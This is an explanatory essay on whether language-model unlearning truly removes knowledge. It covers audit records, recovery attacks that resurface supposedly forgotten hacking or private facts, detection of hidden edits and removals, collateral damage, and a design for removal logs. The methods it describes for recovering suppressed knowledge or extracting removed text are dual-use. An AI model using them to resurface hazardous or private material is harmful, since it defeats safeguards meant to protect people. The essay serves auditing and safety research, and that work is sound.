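Both audits need the checkpoint from before the removal, and Gulati and Wunder's membership score also uses the original model from before the fine-tuning. For a removal by fine-tuning, the record would need at least:

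- hashes of the checkpoints from before and after the removal;
- the origin of the comparison texts, and the score of a retrained model against them;
- the thresholds, and the date on which the company set them;
- the result on every condition for the model that the company deployed;
- a list of all later updates to that model.

A company that didn't want to keep the old checkpoint, which still contains the removed knowledge, could delete it after an auditor had run the tests. Later readers would have the auditor's signed results, but they would have to trust them.

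## Whether the knowledge is gone, and what is lost with it

If a company tests a model and then writes "erased" in its removal record, readers will assume that nobody can recover the knowledge from the model. The entry is false if the knowledge is still there. Whether the knowledge is gone also matters to people who want removals kept confidential, because an entry is more useful to an attacker if the knowledge can still be found. A privacy regulator may have to decide whether hiding someone's data counts as erasing it.

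The company may also have removed a good deal more than it intended without realizing it, and a record that lists only the target would then understate the change.

### Asking the question again

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, about the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then tried six ways of making it forget some of them. Two of the methods leave the model's weights unchanged and alter the input that accompanies the question. Both did badly on ordinary tests once the model had ten or twenty authors to forget, so the researchers gave a harder test only to the other four: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), and AltPO, which also rewards the model for giving a plausible alternative answer.

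The ordinary forgetting score is a p-value from the kind of test that Zhang and colleagues used on NPO. A score near 1 means the test detected hardly any difference from a model never trained on the authors to be forgotten. With two authors to forget, SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, and RMU 0.765. With ten and with twenty authors, all but RMU scored above 0.92.

For the harder test, Gupta and colleagues had a second language model question each of the four unlearned models about the two authors. It put 40 questions in eight styles and reworded the ones that failed. A third model scored every reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a recovery. The recovery rate was 72.8 percent after NPO, 74.7 after SimNPO, 75.3 after AltPO and 84.3 after RMU, compared with 87.5 percent for the model that had unlearned nothing. Microsoft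 Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a blog post from November 30, presents this as a gap between seeming to forget something and resisting attempts to recover it.

These rates are weaker evidence of failed unlearning than they look, because the results include no recovery rate for a model that had never read about the two authors. The paper's main example is an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose birthplace one of the unlearned models correctly gave as Kuwait City. A model that knew nothing about this author might guess that from the surname.

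If a model trained without the authors scored 40 percent by guessing, NPO would have covered (87.5 − 72.8)/(87.5 − 40) = 31 percent of the distance to that model. If the guessing rate were 70 percent, NPO would have covered 84 percent, and the removal would look fairly successful. Until somebody measures that rate, the high forgetting scores and the high recovery rates could both be accurate.

The automated judge adds more uncertainty. A person who checked ten of the replies without seeing the judge's scores agreed with it on seven. Of the other three, the judge had counted two plausible but false answers as recoveries and missed one real recovery. Gupta and colleagues also found that the judge's scores correlated closely (0.924) with how much wording a reply shared with the reference answer. This supports the judge less than it seems to, because a false reply, such as one saying that Basil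 Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Cairo, would also share most of its words with the correct one.

### Looking past the answers

A tester who has a model's weights doesn't need to rely on what the model writes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget hacking knowledge. They concluded in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

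Shone and Dunlap tested 23 checkpoints on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘...* (2026). In the usual format, where the model picks a letter from A to D, some checkpoints scored close to 25 percent, no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then ignored the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the full wording of each answer. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the right answer had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

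Guessing would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time. A model can sometimes spot a right answer from its style, but that probably wouldn't raise the figure above half. So the result is good evidence that those 14 models still held much of the knowledge. It doesn't show that the other nine had lost it, since a different test might have found it in them too.

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which training had hidden the answers. One is that, in some models, text about cybersecurity works like a trigger that disrupts later calculations. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam work this way. A company that chose its method by exam score could therefore record one of the best-hidden cases as its cleanest removal.

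In the second group, which includes gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers and then be suppressed shortly before the output. Training had strengthened some neurons (the small processing units in each layer), usually by a factor of 3 to 50. These neurons are active on every kind of text, so strengthening them could easily affect other subjects as well.

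Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already reached much the same conclusion without examining model internals. They gave an attacker some of the facts that a model was supposed to have lost, then tested the model on other such facts, which nobody could work out from the first group. For knowledge from pre-training, the attacker recovered at least 88 percent of the model's accuracy before unlearning, whichever unlearning method had been used.

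The choice of test facts matters because, as Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, some recovery tests put new information into the model and so reteach the knowledge they are meant to detect. Deeb and Roger largely avoided this by keeping the two groups of facts separate. Feng and colleagues also found that results vary a lot between tasks, so a single recovery rate is a poor basis for a general claim about a method.

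Some attempts to recover removed knowledge fail. The forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an attempt on a model that had been unlearned with a variant of RMU. It recovered no measurable biology knowledge, and the statistics ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. But this was only one kind of attempt on one model, so the knowledge may still be there.

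### Putting numbers on what remains

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, wanted one figure for what a model had lost and another for what it had kept. They take the activations that the old and new models produce for the same text, B and U. They then ask how well these reveal whether the text belongs to the forget set, which they write as Y (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). The information divides up like this:

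I(Y;B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

I(Y;U) = information only in the new model + residual knowledge

Unlearned knowledge is what only the old model's activations reveal. Residual knowledge is what both reveal.

Goel and colleagues estimate the residual part by training a simple classifier on each model's activations and pushing the two classifiers to agree on every text. If half the texts belong to the forget set, somebody who knows nothing starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether each text belongs to it. If the two classifiers can agree on predictions that reduce this to 0.6 bits on average, the residual knowledge is 0.4 bits.

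On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent and 0.08 bits after RMU. Exact retraining left 0.002 bits, so the measure does fall almost to zero when the knowledge is actually removed. Models from two other families gave similar results.

| Method | Forgetting score (Gupta and colleagues) | Recovery rate (Gupta and colleagues) | Residual knowledge (Goel and colleagues) |
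|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |
| Gradient ascent | Not tested | Not tested | 0.41 bits |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 0.26 bits |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 0.14 bits |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | Not tested |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 0.08 bits |
| Exact retraining | – | Not reported | 0.002 bits |

RMU has the lowest residual knowledge of the approximate methods but the highest recovery rate. The two studies used different models, which may explain some of this, but they also measured different things. Goel and colleagues measured whether a model's activations reveal that a text came from the forget set. A model's activations could be much the same for a question about a forgotten author as for any other question even if it can still answer, or could change strongly at the author's name even if it can't.

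Goel and colleagues' estimate is also a lower bound, since a better classifier might find more residual knowledge. As they note, this makes it useful for showing that a removal has failed. They also suggest that a value near zero might certify unlearning, but this is harder to accept because a lower bound can't rule out that much more remains. Residual knowledge did correlate more strongly with the success of two known attacks (0.45 to 0.71) than a standard membership test did (0.24 to 0.51).

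Apart from the results on hacking and other pre-training knowledge, these results all come from tests on facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning. According to the summary of Deeb and Roger's paper on the website of MATS, a research training programme, such tests may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pre-training. If that holds here, the TOFU results somewhat overstate how robust unlearning would be for a chatbot that learned somebody's address from the open web.

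### What disappears along with the target

Developers usually check for unwanted damage with broad exams of general knowledge. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that an unlearned model can do well on such exams and still have lost harmless knowledge that they don't cover. They generated test questions to find these gaps. In the worst case they report, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7 percent of questions that the original model could answer. Because this is the maximum, on questions designed to expose gaps, it doesn't indicate how much an ordinary user would lose.

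In other cases, the damage is so general that it is hard to distinguish from the intended removal. *ShadowBench* (2026) applied gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a retain term, and NPO to two models with 8 billion weights each. Most tests of whether a model has forgotten a person or thing use questions that name it, but *ShadowBench* also tests indirect associations.

| Model | Accuracy on indirect associations, before and after | Accuracy on a separate sanity check, before and after |
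|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100%, then 58 to 69% | 100%, then 74 to 77% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100%, then 35 to 40% | 100%, then 37 to 52% |

Qwen retained well over half of the knowledge targeted for removal and still lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the sanity check. Llama lost much more of the targeted knowledge, but NPO reduced its accuracy almost as much on the sanity check (to 36.5 percent) as on the target (to 35 percent).

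Damage tends to be worst in knowledge close to the target, as with the virology score that fell after RMU. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes existing methods as too coarse because they also harm concepts with related meanings. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the likely reason by controlling, during training, how much internal structure the knowledge to be forgotten shared with the knowledge to be kept. More sharing led to more collateral damage. Varying the sharing deliberately gives better evidence of a cause than comparing subjects that happen to differ.

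*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a single neuron in a Llama model that helps produce the word "John" in two unrelated answers, one naming the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other naming the author of the fourth Gospel. Weakening that neuron to remove hacking knowledge might make the model slightly worse at answering questions about the Bible. This is an inference, and the effect would probably be small, because most facts depend on many neurons. 新智元 reports that for 15 of 18 test facts, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before the model got the fact wrong.

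Removing a fact may also require removing others that follow from it. RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark for knowledge editing, tests whether a model that takes on one changed fact also adjusts the facts that depend on it. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the model should also say that it is in France. With removal, it is harder to decide which related facts should change. If a chatbot is made to forget where someone lives but still names their street's only school as the one opposite their house, a user could work out the address. Yet removing the school as well would deprive everyone else of a harmless public fact. The ShadowBench figures suggest that current methods leave many indirect associations in place while also damaging unrelated knowledge.

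Removing knowledge can also add errors. When researchers disabled the neurons that helped a model recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead. According to 新智元, Shone and Dunlap suspect that some of the false statements AI models make arise in this way, when a plausible answer fills a gap. AltPO deliberately encourages such substitutes. This is harmless with invented authors, but if the method made a chatbot forget a real person's address, the chatbot might give somebody else's instead.

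Removing knowledge can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that the original Llama model refused 98 percent of a set of harmful requests, but refused none after an unlearning method called IDK-AP was applied. The post covers only a handful of checkpoints, so this may be unusual. But a company that removed one dangerous subject this way could have made its model more willing to help with all the others, and a record of lost knowledge wouldn't include that change.

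### Three labels for a removal record

Nobody seems to have proposed standard wording for the result of a removal. Three labels would fit the evidence above, though the labels and their definitions here are inferences from that evidence.

| Label | When a company could use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | It retrained the model without the named material, or holds a valid certificate that the result is practically the same | A hospital retrains a small model without one patient's letters |
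| Suppressed | The method leaves the knowledge in place by design, or a test recovers it more often than from a model that never had it | An answer filter; most likely the 14 checkpoints that still ranked the right answers first |
| Not established | The model has stopped giving the knowledge in ordinary tests, but nobody has shown whether the weights still hold it | The other nine checkpoints |

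The definition of "erased" is strict because a single sound recovery proves that the knowledge was still there, while any number of failed attempts may only mean that the testers didn't try the right one. The available certificates cover much simpler models, so only exact retraining would currently justify calling knowledge "erased" from a large language model.

Even then, the company should apply the label to the material, not the subject, because a model retrained without a novel may still know the plot from reviews.

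Goel and colleagues propose using their two classifiers as a filter, so that the system declines to answer when both strongly connect a question with the forget set. The filter raised the RMU model's forgetting score from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered its general usefulness only from 0.51 to 0.49. A company would have to mark this removal as suppressed, because the filter, like the sampler that Tiwary and colleagues proposed, keeps the original model in service.

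Most removals by approximate unlearning would start out labelled "not established". Companies may dislike that label, and readers could fairly call it vague, though it is less so with the test results next to it. It also leaves room for correction. If somebody later recovers the knowledge, the company can add a dated entry changing the label to "suppressed", without having to explain why it had said the knowledge was gone.

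The label covers only the target, so the record also needs a measured list of what else changed. Suppose a company makes its model forget how to produce a certain toxin. With invented figures, the list might look like this:

- questions about producing the toxin: 81 percent correct before, 27 percent after (guessing gives 25);
- harmless questions about closely related biology: 84 percent before, 71 percent after;
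- a general knowledge exam: 78 percent before, 77 percent after;
- harmful requests on other subjects that the model refuses: 98 percent before, 97 percent after;
- questions about the toxin's medical uses that now get a confident false answer: 2 percent before, 12 percent after.

A medical school reading this would find specific grounds for objection in the second and fifth lines that the first and third would not have shown. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) offers a way to produce the second line. It adds boundary questions to the usual exams, which are harmless questions much closer to the removed subject than those in a general test. The company would still have to decide which neighbouring subjects to cover, and it may not know which matter. It could ask people who work in those fields to write some of the questions.

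The list should also include the number of questions in each group and where they came from, so readers can see which subjects the company never tested.

### When suppression is enough

For some purposes it may not matter that the knowledge is still in the weights. If a developer runs a model only on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, outsiders can't change the model or read its activations. Deeb and Roger's attack depended on changing the model, and Shone and Dunlap needed its activations, so outsiders could use neither method.

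There can also be good reasons to prefer suppression. Like the removable modules that Anthropic describes, it can let trusted users keep access to knowledge that has both good and harmful uses, and a company can undo it if it turns out to be a mistake.

Someone whose address a chatbot gives out may mainly want the chatbot to stop giving it to strangers who ask. By that standard, suppression seems to work reasonably well. Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 questions into seven languages and asked the four unlearned models plainly, without the persistent rewording. Only 33 of 1,116 replies, about 3 percent, shared enough wording with the reference answer to count as leaks. This measure differed from the main test's and could have missed correct answers that were worded differently, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a casual user would learn much less than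 a determined one.

This argument is weakest against a determined user, because the main test by Gupta and colleagues also involved only asking questions, which people can still do when the weights are kept on a server. The company could watch for people who repeatedly ask about the same subject in different words, and limit or close their accounts, but it would need to notice them in time. That may be enough to protect a home address, but one success could be too many if the knowledge is a method of spreading a toxin.

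Suppression also won't satisfy a novelist who objects to any use of a book. And the protection lasts only as long as the company controls access to the model, so a company that marks a removal as "suppressed" should also record that the model is available only through its servers. If it later publishes the weights, or if someone steals them, people will be able to try to recover the knowledge for as long as they like, without anyone monitoring what they ask.

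## Whether outsiders can find a removal nobody disclosed

The labels "erased", "suppressed" and "not established" help only if the company files a removal record. No law described so far requires one for most removals, so the records would be voluntary, and a company could leave out any removal that embarrassed it. If outsiders can find undisclosed removals, they can check the published records against the model and ask about whatever is missing. Otherwise, the public has to trust the company or an inspector.

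Researchers have mostly studied how to detect hidden changes to models with other dangers in mind, such as someone inserting false facts into a downloadable model or an attacker learning what a company wanted forgotten. A historian looking for an undisclosed removal could try the same techniques, but most of them require more access than the historian would have.

### Recognizing an edited fact

Knowledge editing tends to make a model assign an unusually high probability to its new answer. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses this to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones. The researchers tried four editing methods on two small open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with 1,000 edits for each combination of method, model and dataset. For each fact, they recorded the model's hidden state (the numbers in its last layer just before it answers) and the 1,000 highest probabilities it gave to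 possible next words. They trained a simple classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

The classifier's F1 score combines the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts that were flagged. The score was about 50 percent on unedited models, between 91 and 98 percent for edits made with ROME, and between 54 and 81 percent for edits made with MEND, a method that also raises the probabilities of unedited facts.

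A tester doesn't need the company's list of edits to train the classifier. They can train it on edits to their own copy of the original model, then apply it to a fine-tuned version, which worked almost as well for ROME. But they have to know the editing method and already have a list of facts to check. When the edits came from a different collection of facts, the score for one method, MALMEN, fell as low as 7 percent. Someone who suspects that a model's account of a particular massacre was edited could test that suspicion, but without one they wouldn't know which facts to check.

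A company can also change an answer without touching the weights, by adding text to the user's question before the model processes it. Anthropic named changing the prompt as one of three possible methods for its hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put hidden examples in front of questions so that three small models gave false answers. They then trained a classifier to detect this, with an F1 score between 83 and 86 percent when given only the ten highest next-word probabilities, which some companies' programming interfaces provide. In GPT-J, more than 60 percent of the original answers were still among the ten likeliest, so an outsider could sometimes see the old answer just below the new one. However, the classifier was trained on 1,000 hidden prompts of the same kind, so it might miss a short instruction to answer less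 well, which could leave a different pattern.

### Reading an edit from the weights

In their later work on tracing edits, Youssef and colleagues did not need a list of suspected facts. They made 600 edits to a model and used them to train the other weights in the edited layer. For each edit, they put the edited table of weights in place, gave the model the same five meaningless tokens, and trained it to output the answer that the edit had inserted. Across four models and two editing methods, ROME and r-ROME, the trained models output the inserted answer for 88.5 to 99.7 percent of new edits. Accuracy was highest for GPT2-XL and lowest for Qwen2.5.

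This recovers "Paris" but not the Space Needle. A separate classifier predicted the kind of fact edited, such as a location or a mother tongue. Choosing among 30 kinds, it was right 65 percent of the time for GPT2-XL and 27 percent for Llama 3. If a company edited a model to answer "I don't know," outsiders might therefore recover those three words but learn nothing about the subject.

The researchers also tried to undo edits without the original weights, using singular value decomposition. This splits a table of weights W into a sum of simple pieces:

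W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a column of numbers, u, multiplied by a row, v. The number σ gives its size, and the largest piece comes first. A ROME edit is also a column multiplied by a row, so a large enough edit shows up as one of the first pieces.

Suppose a table has 3, 2 and 0.1 down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 20 to the 0.1. The pieces of the edited table have sizes 20.1, 3 and 2. Removing the largest leaves 3, 2 and 0 on the diagonal, which is almost the original table. If the edit had added only 1, the sizes would be 3, 2 and 1.1, and removing the largest would destroy ordinary knowledge and leave the edit in place.

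Real models differ in the same way. In GPT2-XL the largest piece nearly matched the edit, with a similarity of 0.98, while in Llama 3 the similarity was 0.20 and the edit was spread over several pieces. Removing one piece restored the original answer in 87 percent of cases for GPT2-XL but only 5 percent for Llama 3.

| Model | Best share of original answers restored | Pieces removed |
|---|---|---|
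| GPT2-XL | 94% | 11 |
| GPT-J | 80% | 14 |
| Llama 3 | 80% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 63% | 10 |

An edited GPT2-XL placed the headquarters of the Greek army in Glasgow, and reversing the edit restored its original answer, Athens. But when Youssef and colleagues reversed an edit that had made Llama 3 call the singer Doug Paisley a Belgian citizen, it answered "the United States", although the unedited model had said Canada. An outsider without the original model couldn't tell which of these reversals had restored the original answer.

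The same decomposition can suggest that somebody has edited a model, even if the tester has no particular fact in mind. The tester removes one piece after another and counts how many different ways the model continues ordinary Wikipedia text. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations after an edit and 1.37 without one, while Llama 3 gave 1.84 and 1.36. These averages don't show how often the test would wrongly flag an unedited model.

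All of this requires the weights, so it applies mainly to open-weight models. It works best on a single edit, because many edits add up to a change with many pieces, which are harder to separate from the rest. After 1,000 simultaneous edits with MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several tables, the best reversal rate was 47 to 67 percent, depending on the model.

The editing method matters even more. AlphaEdit is designed to disturb other knowledge as little as possible, and it doesn't make the new answer as dominant. Youssef and colleagues could name the inserted answer in only 2 to 3 percent of cases. They could still restore 64 percent of Llama 3's original answers, but only by removing 2,162 pieces. A company could choose such a method to hide an edit, or might choose it only to avoid side effects.

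### Signs of unlearning in ordinary answers

Unlearning usually changes the weights more broadly than an edit does. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to original models and to versions unlearned with RMU or NPO, then trained a classifier to tell which version had produced a response. They report more than 90 percent accuracy even on questions unrelated to the removed subject, and found unlearning easier to detect in larger models.

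For RMU, that figure depends largely on reading the model's activations. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the paper, gives separate results for written responses to general knowledge questions. From these responses, the classifier was right 96 percent of the time for Yi-34B (34 billion weights), 79 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 54 percent for Zephyr-7B, which is close to guessing. NPO did more general damage, and its effects were visible in Zephyr's text 99 to 100 percent of the time.

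A tester can improve weak results by collecting more responses. For everyday chat, the classifier sorted 67.6 percent of Llama's responses correctly. If its errors were independent and equally common for both versions, a majority vote over 101 responses would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Real errors are probably not fully independent. The vote also can only distinguish between two known versions. An ordinary update could change a model's style too, and a classifier trained only on "original" and "unlearned" responses might misclassify the updated model.

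The classifier also needs examples from the model before and after the removal, and a company hiding a removal won't provide them. An outsider could instead remove knowledge from other models, train the classifier on those, and hope that it works on the company's model. Slides by Chen and colleagues call the results of this kind of transfer "strong generalization", while Papernotes describes them as limited because a classifier trained on Llama did poorly on other models. That test used activations, so it offers little help to someone who can see only text.

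A model's text on the removed subject can be more revealing. According to Papernotes, unlearned models often become incoherent when asked about that subject, though they stay fluent elsewhere. If a chatbot explains chemistry clearly but produces gibberish about viruses, its users have good reason to suspect a removal. The company would probably notice this too, and could hide it with a filter or a polite refusal.

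### Naming the forgotten question

To check a removal record, an outsider needs to know what the company removed. In *FUMA*, a 2025 Stanford study, Mou, Deepak and colleagues made copies of Llama-2 7B forget a single question and its answer, then tested whether somebody could pick the forgotten question out of five candidates.

| What the tester can see | Clue | Forgotten question picked |
|---|---|---|
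| Nothing | Guessing | 20% |
| Written answers | GPT-4's judgement of which answer looks most suspicious | 22.5% |
| Probabilities from the unlearned model | How poorly it predicts the text | 20 to 23% |
| Probabilities from both versions | How much its predictions changed | 49% |
| Weights of the unlearned model | Size of the gradient | 41% |
| The same, with the added weights identified | Gradient in the added weights relative to the rest | 99% |

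The gradient measures how strongly further training on a question would change the weights. Unlearning makes the loss unusually steep around the forgotten question, so its gradient stands out. The best method was still right 98 percent of the time with 1,000 candidates. Mou and colleagues also searched 2,878 questions about real public figures, first choosing the most likely people and then comparing individual questions. They found the right question in 27 of 30 models. The method worked about equally well on knowledge from pre-training and from fine-tuning.

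The 99 percent result depends on the tester knowing which weights the unlearning trained. It trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. If a company merged the two sets before publishing the model, the tester could not tell them apart. When Mou and colleagues used gradients from only the original weights, they picked the forgotten question 33 percent of the time. They also told the tester that exactly one candidate had been removed, which nobody investigating a real model would know.

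In their experiments, longer unlearning and removing more questions on the same subject each made the forgotten question easier to identify with gradients. A quick, shallow suppression may therefore be harder to find than a thorough removal. In a system of voluntary records, this would perversely make the companies that removed knowledge most carefully the easiest to catch.

Newer work uses more of the model's internal signals. Munis, Sabato and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on signals from selected attention heads, components that pass information between words, to predict whether the model was trained on a given text. They choose the heads using separate groups of forgotten, retained and unseen texts. An outsider would have to create comparable examples on another model.

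### Comparing two versions

Having both the old and new weights makes the search much easier. Gulati and Wunder's two best detectors, one of which just compares the loss on each text in the two versions, were accurate enough that a tester choosing among five texts would be right at least 97 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent in FUMA. Much of the gap is probably due to differences between the tasks. Gulati and Wunder deleted whole texts by exact retraining and scored the full texts, while the testers in FUMA had the questions without their answers.

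The comparison also took only 0.067 seconds per text on a single graphics card, so someone with both versions of the model could screen a million texts in about 19 hours. They would have to check the flagged texts by hand, because most flags can be false when deletions are rare. They would also need to allow for changes caused by ordinary updates.

Outsiders can make some comparisons without the weights if the company keeps the models from before and after the removal online. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) shows how to infer whether a given text was unlearned by querying both. *TRACE* (October 2026) requires both sets of weights, but it reconstructs unlearned text from their differences with no prior knowledge of the data. It also notes that developers commonly keep old snapshots for audits and for reversing mistakes. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes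 an extraction attack that works even after exact retraining, if people can obtain both models' scores for possible next words.

The tools for exposing a hidden removal can therefore also expose the removed material. That is welcome if a company removed an account of a massacre, but harmful if it removed somebody's address. A company that publishes the old weights can't restrict what people use them for.

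### What each kind of access can show

Most outsiders have only a model's answers. Some can compare two versions of an open model's weights, and hardly any see training records.

| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | That the model has stopped answering, or answers differently, and roughly since when | Whether the company intended the change, and any subject nobody asked about |
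| Weights from before and after | Which texts or subjects changed most, and sometimes the removed text | Who asked for the change and why, and what the company filtered out before training |
| Training records | The filter's rules, the forget set, the date and possibly the request | Anything the company left out of the records or falsified |

Training records rank highest because they can contain the reason for a removal, and because filtering usually leaves no earlier version to compare. But the company writes these records itself and, as Thudi and colleagues showed, can forge a training log. An outsider can learn less about motives from the weights, but the company can't change copies that other people have already downloaded. An inspector should ideally have both and check that they match.

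### Why a missing answer proves little

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a 1974 strike at a local factory, and the chatbot replies that it has no information. The model may never have learned about the strike, may be failing to recall it, or may be withholding it, and the reply can look the same in each case.

When a model can't answer a question, an ordinary gap in its knowledge is by far the most likely explanation, unless removals are very common. If a model normally fails on 300 of 1,000 local facts and a company has removed one more, about one in 301 missing answers is due to the removal.

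A missing answer is more informative when it can be compared with other answers. An earlier version may have described the strike correctly several times, in different words, while the new one never does. If the new version still describes it through the programming interface, the change is probably in the software around the model, as it was with the names that ChatGPT wouldn't write. If it fails through every interface but still describes similar strikes in neighbouring towns, a targeted removal is more plausible but still unproved, since an ordinary update can also make a model lose a fact by accident.

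A correct answer is poor evidence that nothing has been removed. The chatbot may have found the strike through a web search, or the removal may have worked for only some phrasings of the question.

### Asking every version the same questions

Universities, libraries or newspapers could ask each new version of the main chatbots the same large set of questions and keep the dated answers. None of the papers above proposes this as a check on removals, so the design is an inference from their results. Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and American models shows that answers alone can reveal a pattern of withholding across a subject. A permanent programme would make the same kind of comparison between successive versions of a model.

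The questions would have to cover many subjects where nobody yet suspects a removal, because the programme can't go back and question a version that the company has withdrawn. Historians, virologists and local archivists could each write some of them. The testers would need to ask about each fact in several wordings and formats, since a removal may affect only some of them. They would turn off web search where they could, try both the app and the programming interface, and save the next-word probabilities if the company provides them.

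Testers need to ask each question several times because a model's answers vary. If the old and new versions both answer a question correctly 70 percent of the time, asking each version once will produce a correct old answer and a wrong new one in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent of cases. The chance that the new version will answer wrongly ten times in a row is about six in a million.

Scores for whole subjects vary less by chance. If a model usually scores 80 percent on 200 questions about a subject, chance would move its score by more than 8 points in at most about one comparison in twenty. But a programme covering 500 subjects would get up to 25 false alarms with every release, so it would have to retest each suspicious result with new questions.

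A programme like this could show when a model lost a broad area of knowledge, whether its knowledge of related subjects was unaffected, and whether competing models lost the same material. It could also distinguish open refusals from confident false answers. It would be much less likely to detect the removal of one obscure fact, and it couldn't show whether the weights still held the missing knowledge.

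If the questions were public, a developer could pass by training the model to answer exactly those, so the organizers would need to keep some secret until a version was retired. They would also need to use ordinary accounts, because companies now give different users different access to the same model, and a well-known tester might get better answers than a teenager or an unverified researcher.

Suppose the virology score fell from 80 to 60 percent between two releases while the chemistry and general biology scores stayed level, and new questions gave the same result. The organizers could publish their evidence and ask the company for its removal record. If the company replied that it had removed nothing and the loss was an accident of training, the organizers could show that users had lost access to the knowledge, but not that the reply was false.

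## Whether a record can be reviewed without revealing what was removed

A company can more easily deny a removal if nothing commits it to the contents of its records before a dispute begins. It could use cryptography to commit to each record on the day it writes it, without publishing the contents. The company could then show some fields to everyone and the rest only to an inspector, and prove that it hasn't altered any of them since. Website certificates and signed AI models already use most of the necessary techniques. Nobody seems to have combined them into a log of removals from AI models, so most of this design is an inference.

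### One request from start to finish

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the chatbot made up a story in which he was a convicted murderer. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's reply that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models. A removal record could have shown him which version stopped making the claim and whether OpenAI had tested for it.

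The following example is invented. A teacher in Galway finds that a chatbot sometimes tells people she was convicted of theft in 2016. She has no convictions, and on March 3 she asks the company to stop it. The company checks the documents she sends and then asks the model 200 questions about her. The model repeats the claim in 46 answers.

The company could block her name with a filter, but that would also hide everything true about her. OpenAI had the same problem with a man whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts, such as his name, but only by filtering all information about him.

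In the teacher's case, the company fine-tunes the model instead and asks the 200 questions again. This time the claim never appears. If the model still made it in 1.5 percent of answers, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The true rate is therefore probably lower than that, at least for questions like the ones the company asked. It then fills in this record:

| Field | Entry for the teacher | Who may read it | Who may read it for a dangerous subject |
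|---|---|---|---|
| Exact content | That she was convicted of theft in 2016 | Inspector | Inspector |
| Model before and after | 5.2 and 5.2.1, with hashes | Public | Public |
| Category | False statement about a private person | Public | Public |
| Reason | Her documents show no conviction | Inspector | Public, in general terms |
| Authority | Standing rule on false statements | Public | Public |
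| Approver | A privacy manager's name | Sealed until the company retires 5.2.1 | Public |
| Method | Fine-tuning | Public | Public |
| Status | Not established | Public | Public |
| Tests | Claim in 46 of 200 answers before, none after | Public | Sealed until nobody can use the old version |
| Side effects | Declines 9 of 100 questions about her career, up from 2 | Inspector | Public |
| Review date | Next major release | Public | Public |
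| Appeal route | Company's appeals officer, then the regulator | Public | Public |

The company can't call the claim "erased". If the model made up the conviction, no training document contains it, so there is no forget set to leave out and nothing to test by exact retraining.

The teacher receives the whole record except the manager's name. The company publishes the public fields once a quarter, together with those from many other countries, so that nobody can trace a lone entry to her.

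In May she tries the chatbot in Irish, and it repeats the claim. The appeals officer finds it in 7 of 50 Irish answers. The company retrains the model with questions in both languages and adds questions about her career to the retain set. It leaves the first entry as it was and files a second, which changes the first entry's status to "suppressed" and gives the new results.

A later release might generate the false conviction again, so the company has to test every new model with the same questions. To do that, it must keep a record of the claim she wanted removed.

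### A dangerous subject that nobody asked to remove

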